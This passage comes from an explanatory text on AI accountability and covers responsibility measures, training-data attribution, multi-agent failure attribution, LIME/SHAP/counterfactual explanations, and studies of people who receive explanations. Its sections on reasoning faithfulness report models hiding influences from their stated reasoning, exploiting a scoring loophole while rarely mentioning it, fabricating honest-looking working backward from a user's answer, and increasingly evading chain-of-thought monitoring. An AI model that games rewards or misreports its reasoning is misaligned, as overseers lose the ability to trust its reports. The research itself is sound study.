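| Cut-off | Missed payments | Recent move | Reason |
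|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 1 | Removing either mark gets her the loan |
| 620 | 1 | 0 | The missed payments decide the case with or without the move |
| 635 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Each mark is enough for a refusal by itself |
| 650 | 0 | 0 | Even a clean file would score only 640 |

The same mark can be fully responsible for a refusal, partly responsible or irrelevant, depending on the cut-off the bank chose. A refusal letter that lists the causes but not the cut-off therefore omits important information.

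The table treats the cut-off as fixed, but an investigator could choose to treat it as something that could have been different. The second row would then change, because lowering the cut-off from 620 to 600 makes the move decisive and raises its degree from 0 to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that the right choice of variables may not be obvious. A bank would probably prefer an analysis that covers only the applicant's file, because every cause it found would then be about her.

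The degrees can add up to more than 1. In the 6–5 election, six people each have a degree of 1. The degrees would also be a poor basis for dividing up a fine. A manager who approves a harmful system alone has a degree of 1. If she gets ten colleagues to vote on it with her and all eleven say yes, her degree falls to 1/6, although she approved the system in both cases. A company could use this to make everyone's responsibility look small, which is a new version of Bovens's problem of many hands.

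Still, Chockler and Halpern's measure fits how people judge responsibility in groups. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reports experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people assigned responsibility to members of a group that had played a triangle-counting game. The measure predicted their judgements better than either the but-for test or a rule based on how far each player's answer was from the right one.

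The degree is easy to calculate with two marks but becomes hard to calculate as factors are added. Thirty yes-or-no factors have more than a billion combinations, and Chockler and Halpern prove that the general problem belongs to a class for which nobody knows a reliably fast method. Someone investigating a large model therefore has to test only some of the factors and may miss the one that mattered.

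### Causing harm and deserving blame

At a cut-off of 600, the applicant's decision to move house and the earlier lender's report each have a degree of responsibility of 1 for the refusal, even if the report was accurate. Neither the applicant nor the lender did anything wrong. Chockler and Halpern say their definition leaves out a person's intentions and alternatives, both of which seem necessary for moral judgement. Legal liability also depends on whether someone breached a duty, unless the liability is strict.

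They do offer a separate measure of *blame*, which depends on what a person believed before acting. Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But each thought there was a one-in-ten chance of being the killer, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10. In general, a person's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility she should have expected to bear, averaged over the possibilities as she saw them.

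In the loan example, suppose a clerk at the bureau matches missed payments to the applicant's file, thinking there is a 2% chance that they belong to someone else. They do belong to someone else, and the bank refuses the applicant because of the error. The clerk is fully responsible in the causal sense, but her degree of blame is only 0.02. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, stresses that the degree of blame is subjective, since it depends on the person's own probabilities. If the dates of birth were different and a careful clerk would have put the chance of a mistake at 90%, her degree of blame by that standard is 0.9. A court would often care more about the careful clerk's standard.

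Records can help with this too, if they include what people knew. Emails and test reports might show what Uber's managers believed about the risk of a one-second delay, which the Tempe log could not show.

*Towards Responsible AI* proposes analysing a system's apparent intentions after an accident by comparing what it did with what it could have done. Suppose the best possible driving would have left a 5% chance of hitting a pedestrian and the worst an 85% chance. The difference, 80 percentage points, measures the car's *agency*, or how much its choices mattered. If its actual driving carried a 15% chance, it was 10 points above the minimum out of a possible 80, which gives an *intention quotient* of 0.125. A low quotient suggests that the car was not driving as if to hit anyone. It doesn't show whether the engineers, who may have to answer for the accident, were careful.

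### Tracing an output to training data

The model learned the extra 20-point penalty for moving house after missing payments from past borrowers' records. To test whether one borrower's record mattered, the bureau could delete it, retrain the model and compare the scores. This applies the but-for test to training data. Retraining a large model for each record would take far too much computation.

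*Influence functions* estimate how a model's output would change if a training record were removed, without retraining the model. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied the technique, which comes from statistics, to modern machine learning in 2017. The estimate combines how much small changes to the model's internal settings would alter its error on that record, how sharply its error on the rest of the data would rise as those settings moved from their trained values, and how much the output depends on them.

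Suppose that, in a very simple model, the bureau estimates the risk for people with both marks as the share of similar borrowers who defaulted, and 40 out of 100 did. Without one of the defaulters, the share would be 39 out of 99, which is 0.606 percentage points lower. The influence estimate approximates this change without recalculating the share. It is the difference between that borrower's outcome (100%) and the average (40%), divided by the number of borrowers (100), which gives 0.6 points.

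The example also shows why such tracing rarely finds a single cause. If the bureau adds the extra penalty whenever the share is above 35%, it would have to delete eight defaulters' records to remove the penalty. No single record is therefore a but-for cause, and if deletions are the only changes allowed, each defaulter's record has a degree of responsibility of 1/8.

In a large language model, the influence is spread much more widely. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic applied an approximate version of the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts) and found that typical outputs did not seem to come from a handful of memorised passages. Newer methods, such as TRAK, compress the calculation so that it can cover more data. But all these methods rely on approximations that are less reliable for large neural networks than for simple models.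 Checking an estimate properly also requires retraining the model, which is practical only for small models.

Search tools are an alternative that takes less computation. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds passages in a model's training data that match its output word for word. A match is useful evidence that the model was trained on the text, but the model might have produced the same sentence without it. Both approaches require access to the training data, which most companies keep secret, so an outside forum would usually need the company's cooperation or a court order.

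### Finding the step where AI agents went wrong

A team of AI agents leaves a long log. In a typical system, several language models take turns, with one making a plan, another browsing the web, and another writing code. If the browsing agent copies the wrong price and a writing agent puts it into a contract, the log contains both steps, but someone has to work out which step caused the error.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could identify which agent caused a failure and when. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer realistic questions. An algorithm designed most of the systems, but the benchmark also includes Magentic-One, a more mature system designed by hand.

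The correct answer for each failure was the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Three experts read the logs and identified which agent made this error and at which step. This took about 84 hours, or roughly 27 minutes per failure, partly because they sometimes had to check whether the information was on the websites the agent had visited. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations and settled these by discussion.

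The researchers then had language models look for the mistake by reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly judging which half contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step, or 8.77% for the step in the hand-designed system. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

Results have improved since, mainly through models built for the purpose. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes AgenTracer, a model trained on 2,500 failures with the faulty steps marked. *StepFinder* (2026) reports beating the best method based on a general language model by 9.52% on logs from algorithm-designed systems and by more than 200% on the more complex logs from hand-designed ones, although tripling a very low score can still leave most answers wrong. *ASCon* (2026) reports the highest figures, with the right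 agent identified in 81.58% of cases and the right step in 63.90%, averaged across categories. But its main test used different failures, so the rise from 14.2% doesn't measure progress on the same task.

Naming the agent is easier than naming the step, partly because the scoring is more lenient. The same agent acts several times, so an answer can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out. The study also raises the possibility that language models encode the right answer internally but don't output it, in which case better extraction methods might help.

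There may not be a single right answer to which step caused a failure, though. If correcting either step 3 or step 9 would have saved the task, Who&When counts only step 3. That convention is reasonable for debugging but would be odd for a court, which might care more that the agent at step 9 had a last chance to catch the mistake. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead allows a failure to have several contributing steps and combines different annotators' views of them.

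The Who&When experts also had to imagine what would have happened after a correction. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) objects that the alternative should actually be run. The tool *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does this by having the agent take a step again, letting the run continue, and measuring how much the chance of failure changes.

Rerunning a step also reruns the later steps, which might go better by luck. Suppose an agent fails a ten-step task. If it starts again from step 4, 70 out of 100 runs succeed, but if it keeps the original step 4 and starts again from step 5, only 15 out of 100 do. Steps 5 to 10 run again in both cases, so the difference points to step 4. *Causal Agent Replay* has its own rule for separating these effects. For failures that several steps produce together, it uses Shapley values, a method of dividing credit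 among interacting factors. Its validation used artificial failures with known causes. Real failures are harder to replay because websites change and an agent can't unsend an email.

The best figures for step accuracy are below two-thirds, so investigators can use these tools to decide where to start reading, but a court shouldn't treat their answers as findings. Even a correct answer identifies only the software that failed, not who is responsible for it. That may help to decide who is liable if one company supplied the browsing agent and another the writing agent, but if a single company built and ran all the agents, the regulator already knew whom to question.

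### What logs leave out and what they cost

People also struggle to read agents' logs. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* that agents now run for hours or days and produce long, messy text that nobody designed for human readers. Their tool splits a log into turns and labels what the agent did in each, using 10 types of action and 120 finer categories. A language model and a human coder agreed fairly well on the types of action (0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but this check covered only 20 sentences. The labels make it quicker to see that an agent planned, searched and then changed its plan. They don't identify what caused a failure, and some of them describe the agent's stated reasoning, which may not match how it actually reached its decision.

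Logs are also a poor record of whether anyone had good reasons for a decision. Azarang quotes a technical definition of traceability that includes the degree to which each part of a product "establishes its reason for existing", but objects that the records don't show whether the reason is adequate. The bank's log might record a manager's approval of the 600 cut-off, with her name and the exact time, without showing a regulator whether she read the report first.

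People may tamper with records or avoid making them. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who work with algorithmic systems in 21 countries. Of these, 87% said their organisation kept automatic records, but 16% had found problems such as missing details or inconsistencies. Twenty-three said employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described colleagues making "mass changes to information" to meet their targets and reversing them after the audit. The percentages are rough because the respondents came from an online panel and most had no more than five years' experience. Still, a log is weak evidence if the people under investigation can edit it, which is a good argument for publishing commitments to records as they are made.

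Keeping records has drawbacks for other people too. In the same survey, 47% said that their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one respondent mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". 41% reported records about users. Only 18% saw reuse of the data as a concern, which seems complacent. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) warns that an attacker with access to a detailed audit trail might learn how an algorithm works and how to defeat it.

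Logging also takes up storage and can slow down a system that has to respond immediately. Chappidi and colleagues cite mobile apps that generated gigabytes of audit data within minutes. A credit bureau can easily keep a copy of each file and score, but a carmaker could not keep every camera image from every journey and would have to decide what to discard before it knew which journeys would end in a crash.

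Data protection law pushes organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, but an investigator may need that data years later. In Chappidi and colleagues' example of a British police force's face recognition system, deleting the images of people the system did not recognise protected their privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system was fair. Cryptography does not remove this conflict. The bureau can publish a commitment to the applicant's file without revealing the file, but nobody can rebuild the file from the commitment. The bureau therefore still has to keep the original for as long as the applicant might want to challenge the refusal.

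## Tests of whether explanations match what the system did

A credit bureau that has kept its records can rerun an applicant's case, but the applicant normally receives a post-hoc explanation. Lenders and researchers mostly use LIME, SHAP or counterfactual explanations. These can differ for the same refused loan without any of them being wrong, because the methods are designed to answer different questions.

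### LIME: imitating the model near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed explaining a black box's output with a simple model that imitates it on similar inputs. Applied to the refused loan, their method, LIME, works roughly like this:

1. Make variations of the applicant's file by removing the missed payments, the recent move or both.
2. Run each variation through the bureau's model. Her own file scores 580, and the variations score 630, 610 and 640.
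3. Give more weight to the files that are most like hers.
4. Find the simple model that fits the weighted scores best. Here it starts from a fixed number and takes off a fixed amount for each mark.
5. Report those amounts as the explanation.

Suppose her own file gets a weight of 1, a file with one mark removed gets 1/3, and the clean file gets 1/9. The best fit takes off 45 points for the missed payments and 25 for the move. It is within four points of the true score for her file and the two files with one mark removed, but about 11 points too high for the clean file, because LIME gives more weight to files closer to hers. No simple model of this kind can match all four scores, because the two marks together lower her score by more than the sum of their separate effects.

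Somebody has to choose the weights. If all four files count equally, the same procedure gives deductions of 40 and 20 points. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that when a black box behaves irregularly even very close to the case, there may be no faithful simple model. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits and reporting that too.

LIME is good at exposing crude mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a model that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the model relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A developer who learns this will fix the data, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the weights LIME gives to each word are exactly right.

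### SHAP: dividing up the score

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based their method, SHAP, on Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings among its players. To explain why the applicant scored 60 points less than someone with a clean file, one adds her two marks to a clean file in every possible order and averages the change that each mark makes:

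| Order | Missed payments | Recent move |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments first | 640 to 610: −30 | 610 to 580: −30 |
| Move first | 630 to 580: −50 | 640 to 630: −10 |
| Average | −40 | −20 |

The general formula for factor *i* is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of factors other than *i*. |S| is the number of factors in the set, M is the total number of factors, and f is the model's score. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the factors in S come before *i*. With two factors, this share is always 1/2.

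The scores of −40 and −20 add up to the 60-point drop. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only scores of this type that always add up this way and meet two other reasonable conditions. LIME's scores of −45 and −25 add up to a 70-point drop, which is 10 points more than the applicant lost.

It is tempting to read −20 as the number of points she would get back if the move dropped off her file. In fact she would get back 30 and score 610. Without the missed payments she would get back 50, not 40. Each mark is a but-for cause of the refusal, but nobody could work this out from the Shapley values alone. Another model could produce the same explanation:

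| File | Bureau's model | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 640 | 640 |
| Missed payments only | 610 | 590 |
| Recent move only | 630 | 610 |
| Both marks | 580 | 580 |
| Shapley values | −40 and −20 | −40 and −20 |

Under the second model, an applicant who waits a year for the move to drop off her file scores 590 and gets another refusal. The Shapley values are correct for both models. They divide up a difference in scores, but the applicant wants to know what would change the decision.

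Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for model types about as flexible as ordinary neural networks, someone who sees only the scores from SHAP or a similar method cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing at whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. A score of zero also doesn't show that an input makes no difference. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose researchers made this inference, concluding from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the measured benefit of the treatment.

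The theorem does not apply to very simple models, and it doesn't show that SHAP usually misleads people. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets. They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly argues that most failures of these methods happen because people ask questions the methods were not designed to answer, such as what caused a decision.

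### Counterfactuals: changing the decision

Counterfactual explanations answer the applicant's question more directly. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) defines them as statements of what the output would have been if certain inputs had been different and everything else had stayed the same. The applicant could learn that she would have scored 630 without the missed payments, and 610 without the move.

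With more inputs, a computer has to search for a suitable change. Wachter and colleagues have it look for an altered file that makes this total as small as possible:

λ × (altered file's score − target score)² + distance from the real file

The search starts with a small λ, which sets the penalty for missing the target, and raises it until the altered file gets close enough to the target. The method measures how far the altered file is from the original by dividing each change by how much that entry typically varies between people, then adding the results. This favours changing only a few entries.

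Anyone with access to the model can easily check a counterfactual by running the model on the altered input. But a counterfactual reveals only some of the factors behind a decision. Wachter and colleagues tested their method on a small neural network that predicted law students' grades partly from their race. Some of the counterfactuals for black students changed their race, which shows that race affected those predictions. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, although the same network made their predictions. A counterfactual that doesn't mention race is therefore not evidence that race was irrelevant.

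### Checking explanations against broken models and known answers

Researchers usually don't know the right explanation of a complex model, so they can't check a method's explanations against it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) instead tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's output, by breaking the model. A faithful map should change when the model stops working properly.

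"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested methods that produce maps meant to show which parts of an image led to a model's answer. The first test replaced the model's trained settings with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. The second shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a model until it had memorised more than 95% of them, so it had learned nothing real about what the images showed. Among the methods tested, plain gradients and GradCAM passed, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. The maps from the two that failed barely changed in the first test, however much of the model was randomised. They looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes in a picture without using a trained model. Such maps can still convince people, because an outline of a bird looks like a good reason for the answer "bird".

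*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Even a pass shows only that a map depends on the model in some way.

Researchers can also test explanations on artificial data, for which they decide which inputs matter and so know the right answer. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) did this with tabular data like that used by lenders and found that no method was best in all conditions. This matters because the methods often contradict one another. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they ran into such disagreements in their daily work.

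An explanation can describe a model accurately and still mislead people about which inputs are related to the outcome. Haufe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature salience* that methods for scoring the importance of inputs systematically give importance to some that carry no information about the outcome but help the model interpret other inputs. Suppose people's card balances are higher just before payday. A good credit model might use the day of the month to correct for this. The day is unrelated to whether somebody will repay, but it would still get an importance score, and a customer who read "day of the month" in her refusal letter would reasonably think the bank's decision made no sense.

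### The trouble with complex models

Ranking inputs by how much a model relies on them is also difficult when the inputs overlap, as income and the ratio of debt to income tend to. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can be at once faithful to the model, stable when the developer retrains it, and complete, meaning it puts every input in order. If two inputs carry the same information, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and an equally good one that relies more on the second. A ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them, unless it ties the two inputs, which makes it incomplete.

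They also retrained models on 77 public datasets, changing only the random numbers used in training, and the rankings were unstable in 68% of the datasets. Averaging over at least 25 models made reversals rare, but it meant reporting ties.

Despite this instability, the explanation can be right about the particular model that refused the applicant. But it means that her "principal reason", in the language of the US credit rules, may have depended on a random number.

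In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues call an explanation informative if it tells the recipient more than the output does, by narrowing down how the model might treat other cases. Shapley values for decision trees of unlimited size don't meet this standard, because whatever values the recipient gets, the model could still treat other people in any of the ways that were possible before. The values become informative if the recipient knows that the tree has only a few levels. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for several other methods, including counterfactuals. Post-hoc explanations therefore work best for models that are already fairly simple, where they are least needed.

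The applicant may care more about whether the refusal was a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a counterfactual can only show a mistake somewhere near her case, and they prove related results for other methods. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a *larger* loan would have raised her chances. This seems absurd, but even if it is, she has shown only that the model's estimate of somebody's risk is wrong somewhere near her case. The estimate may still fall on the correct side of the cut-off for everyone, including her.

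An explanation can also be an anchor, which is a rule that nearly guarantees a particular decision. Suppose a bank tells a rejected loan applicant that people with the same two marks against them are nearly always refused, and she replies that a salary as high as hers should be enough for a loan. If she is right about salaries, and enough similar applicants have both the marks and the salary, then the model is wrong about at least one of them, though not necessarily about her.

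All these theorems assume that the applicant's intuitions are correct. People's intuitions about credit are often wrong, so in practice the explanation would prove even less.

### When the explainer has something to lose

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that these explanations fail when the company providing them and the person receiving them have opposing interests, because the company can shape an explanation in many ways without saying anything false. Developers who use LIME to debug their own model want an accurate explanation, while a bank explaining a refusal to someone who might sue also has an interest in protecting itself.

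It can choose the method, the method's settings, the group of people with whom it compares the applicant, and even the model. In the loan example, every row of this table is a correct calculation on the same model:

| Explanation | Missed payments | Recent move |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, compared with a clean file | −40 | −20 |
| SHAP, compared with people who missed payments but have not moved | 0 | −30 |
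| SHAP, compared with people who moved but have not missed payments | −50 | 0 |
| LIME, giving more weight to similar files | −45 | −25 |

If the bank is worried about complaints that it penalises people for moving, it can use the third row, which leaves out her move. That row explains why she scored lower than other people who have moved, but that is not what she asked.

Bordt and colleagues found that real data can leave a lot of freedom in choosing an explanation. In a standard German credit dataset with 20 inputs per person, each individual had more than 100 counterfactual explanations, so a bank could leave out any that looked bad. The explanations also depended on the choice of model. When they generated counterfactuals for a typical person from one model, fewer than half also worked for a second model that had reached the same decision. On a medical dataset, two models agreed on 94%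 of their predictions, yet their Shapley values could differ considerably even for a patient about whom they agreed.

LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial files, many of which look unlike any real person's. A dishonest company could therefore build a model that discriminates against real applicants but shows no bias on the artificial files, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleanly when they detected an emissions test. Bordt and colleagues cite demonstrations that this works, but they think a company rarely needs it because ordinary choices already leave so much room to shape the explanations.

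They expect simple interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, though they knew of no research that had tested this in a dispute.

### Planting a hint in a language model's question

Language models can generate explanations of their reasoning as they work out an answer. To test whether these explanations are faithful, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. When the model switches to that answer, they check whether its explanation mentions the hint. The model very probably would not have switched without the hint, so a faithful explanation would include it.

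*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) reports an early test of whether models' explanations match how they reached their answers, run on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In some prompts, the right answer in every worked example was (A). In others, the user remarked that a certain answer seemed right. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the answer the prompt had nudged the model towards, and only one mentioned the nudge. The others gave ordinary-sounding reasons for a wrong answer.

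Newer models write out much longer reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning often omits what influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two of these models with six types of hint. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not a sign of faithfulness. The researchers also trained a model on tasks whose scoring had a loophole. The model learned to use the loophole in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six tasks it mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

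Simple hints are the easiest influence for a model to leave out of its stated reasoning, because it can use them without working anything out in writing. The evaluator METR (2025), in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, used hints complicated enough to need written working, and the stated reasoning nearly always revealed them. This suggested that stated reasoning is a good guide to difficult thinking, even if it is a poor guide to small influences. But models can do more and more without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reports that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (November 2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the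 model lifecycle?*, found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

For a lender, small influences on a decision may matter most. A surname that suggests an applicant's ethnicity is much more like a planted hint than a difficult calculation.

Whoever runs a language model can also influence the kind of reasons it gives. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen and colleagues gave three models dilemmas such as whether to reveal that favouritism had decided an appointment. Two of the researchers then sorted a sample of the written rationales by type. Of the original LLaMA model's rationales, 40% appealed to safety rules and another 40% to principles like honesty. After further training on examples that broke social norms, 85% of its rationales appealed to self-interest, such as protecting a reputation. When instructed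 to be honest and fair, the retrained model appealed to moral principles again in every sampled case. The opposite instruction alone led the original model to appeal to self-interest in 85% of its rationales.

The sample had only about 20 rationales for each combination of training and instruction, so 85% means roughly 17. The study also did not test faithfulness, and the models often changed their decisions along with their reasons. It does show that a deployer can change a model's stated principles with a few sentences that the recipient never sees. A forum that receives such a rationale should therefore also ask for the instructions. Nguyen and colleagues add that the models trained to break norms gave especially explicit and consistent reasons, which could make their accounts harder to challenge than confused ones.

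### Reading internal activity

Researchers don't have to rely on a model's own account if they can read what happens inside it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using a substitute network that imitates the model but is made of parts that people can often interpret, such as one that responds to numbers ending in 9. They traced which parts contributed to an answer, then strengthened or suppressed the corresponding activity in the original model to check whether the answer changed as expected.

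When Claude added 36 and 59, one set of parts estimated the rough size of the total while another computed that the last digit must be 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It had presumably learned to explain addition from what people write about it and learned to do addition separately, so its explanation could be wrong even though nobody had given it a reason to mislead anyone.

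In the same work, the researchers gave the model a calculation that was too hard for it, along with a user's suggested answer. The model's written steps looked like an honest attempt, but its internal activity showed it working backwards from the suggestion to find an intermediate number that would lead to that answer.

This is much better evidence than a model's own explanation, but it is hard to get. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the substitute network is an imperfect copy. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has found a complete account of a model's mechanisms difficult to achieve, and is turning to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text have worked better,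 and Anthropic runs monitors based on them in its products. The team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

An outside forum faces an additional difficulty because reading a model's internal activity requires access to the model itself, and usually to expensive tools and specialists. The developer has all of these and may also be the party under investigation.

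### What a forum should do with an explanation

A regulator who receives the bank's explanation could treat it as a claim to check, like any other statement from a party with an interest in the outcome. To check it, she has to be able to run the model. Bordt and colleagues argue that she then no longer needs the explanation, because she can investigate the decision directly. This is clearly right in the loan case, where she can remove the move from the file, see the score rise to 610, and ignore whether the move's importance is −20 or zero.

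The argument is less convincing when a model has thousands of inputs, because the regulator can't test every combination. An explanation may help her decide where to start, as it did for the developers of the model that relied on the word "Posting". But she shouldn't stop there, since the bank has no reason to point her towards its worst inputs. She could also fix the method, its settings and the comparison group before any dispute arises. The bank then couldn't pick a new explanation for each complaint, though it could still choose among equally accurate models.

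The applicant is in a weaker position because she usually can't run the model. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) says that challenging a LIME or SHAP explanation means challenging a different system's approximation, not the model's own reasoning. That is a fair description of LIME, but exact Shapley values and counterfactuals are true statements about the model's outputs. Their weakness is that someone else chose which statements to make. If the applicant could submit a few altered versions of her file and see the scores, as Freiesleben and colleagues recommend, she could choose for herself which changes to test.

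An explanation from an interested party is not sufficient for accountability, because a forum that has only the explanation cannot tell whether it is faithful and complete or selective. A forum that can rerun the decision can often do without an explanation. With a language model, the forum would ask the same question many times, with and without the detail it suspects affected the decision. Access to the model and the original file is therefore more valuable to a forum than a well-written account of them.

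## Experiments on people who receive explanations

People who cannot rerun a model, such as doctors, loan officers and applicants, might still use an explanation to notice a mistake, contest it or blame the right party. Researchers have tested the first use many times and the other two much less often.

### Spotting a model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 online workers, that tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. In the first, 1,250 people estimated what apartments in New York had sold for. Most had a model to help them, and about half of these could see its formula while the rest saw only its predictions. The simplest version of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

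The key test used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two surplus bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's price, making it much too high. People who could see the formula gave estimates *closer* to this price than people who couldn't. The difference was small, about 0.2 standard deviations judging by the published test statistics. It was about 0.34 when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 people and prices typical of the US as a whole.

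The formula seems to have distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. It returned in the fourth, with 800 people, at about 0.37 standard deviations, but nearly disappeared when an on-screen message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. A lender could similarly flag files unlike those the model was trained on, without having to explain the model.

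In the first experiment, people who saw the simple formula also said they were more confident in the model than people who saw only the predictions of a more complex one. But they followed its predictions no more closely, so what people say about trusting a system may be a poor guide to how they use it.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in earlier studies where explanations improved people's decisions, the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one of them, people working alone could identify fake hotel reviews 51% of the time. With the AI's help they reached 75%, which was still below the AI's own 87%. When the gap is that wide, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not they can tell when it is wrong.

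Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Each condition had about 100 people. Some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation, such as the words that LIME picked out as important. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw LIME's explanation. The AI alone scored 84%. Adding explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on any of the three tasks.

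When the AI was wrong, explaining its chosen answer lowered people's accuracy on the beer reviews and logic questions but raised it by about 5% on the book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes about books anyway and learned to rely on it less. They write in their abstract that explanations made people accept the AI's recommendation "regardless of its correctness", which is too broad a claim for the book reviews.

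### Clinicians with a biased model

Specialists such as doctors might get more out of an explanation than online workers do. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They also saw an AI model's predictions, which the researchers had made systematically biased for half of these patients. About half of the clinicians also received image-based explanations.

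| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, which is small enough to be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the study does not rule out a useful benefit. But even a 7.2-point improvement would have undone less than two-thirds of the harm the model did to accuracy. Jabbour and colleagues say recent regulatory guidance recommended explanations as a safeguard against bad models, and this result is a problem for that recommendation.

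The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* includes a similar result. In one study it covers, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was not significant.

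The reviewers rated only eight studies, 15.7% of the total, as having a low risk of bias. They considered the most rigorous to be an experiment in which 118 people each saw one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but none of those outcomes measures whether people catch a system's mistakes. The participants were also not medical experts.

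### When a language model argues for its answer

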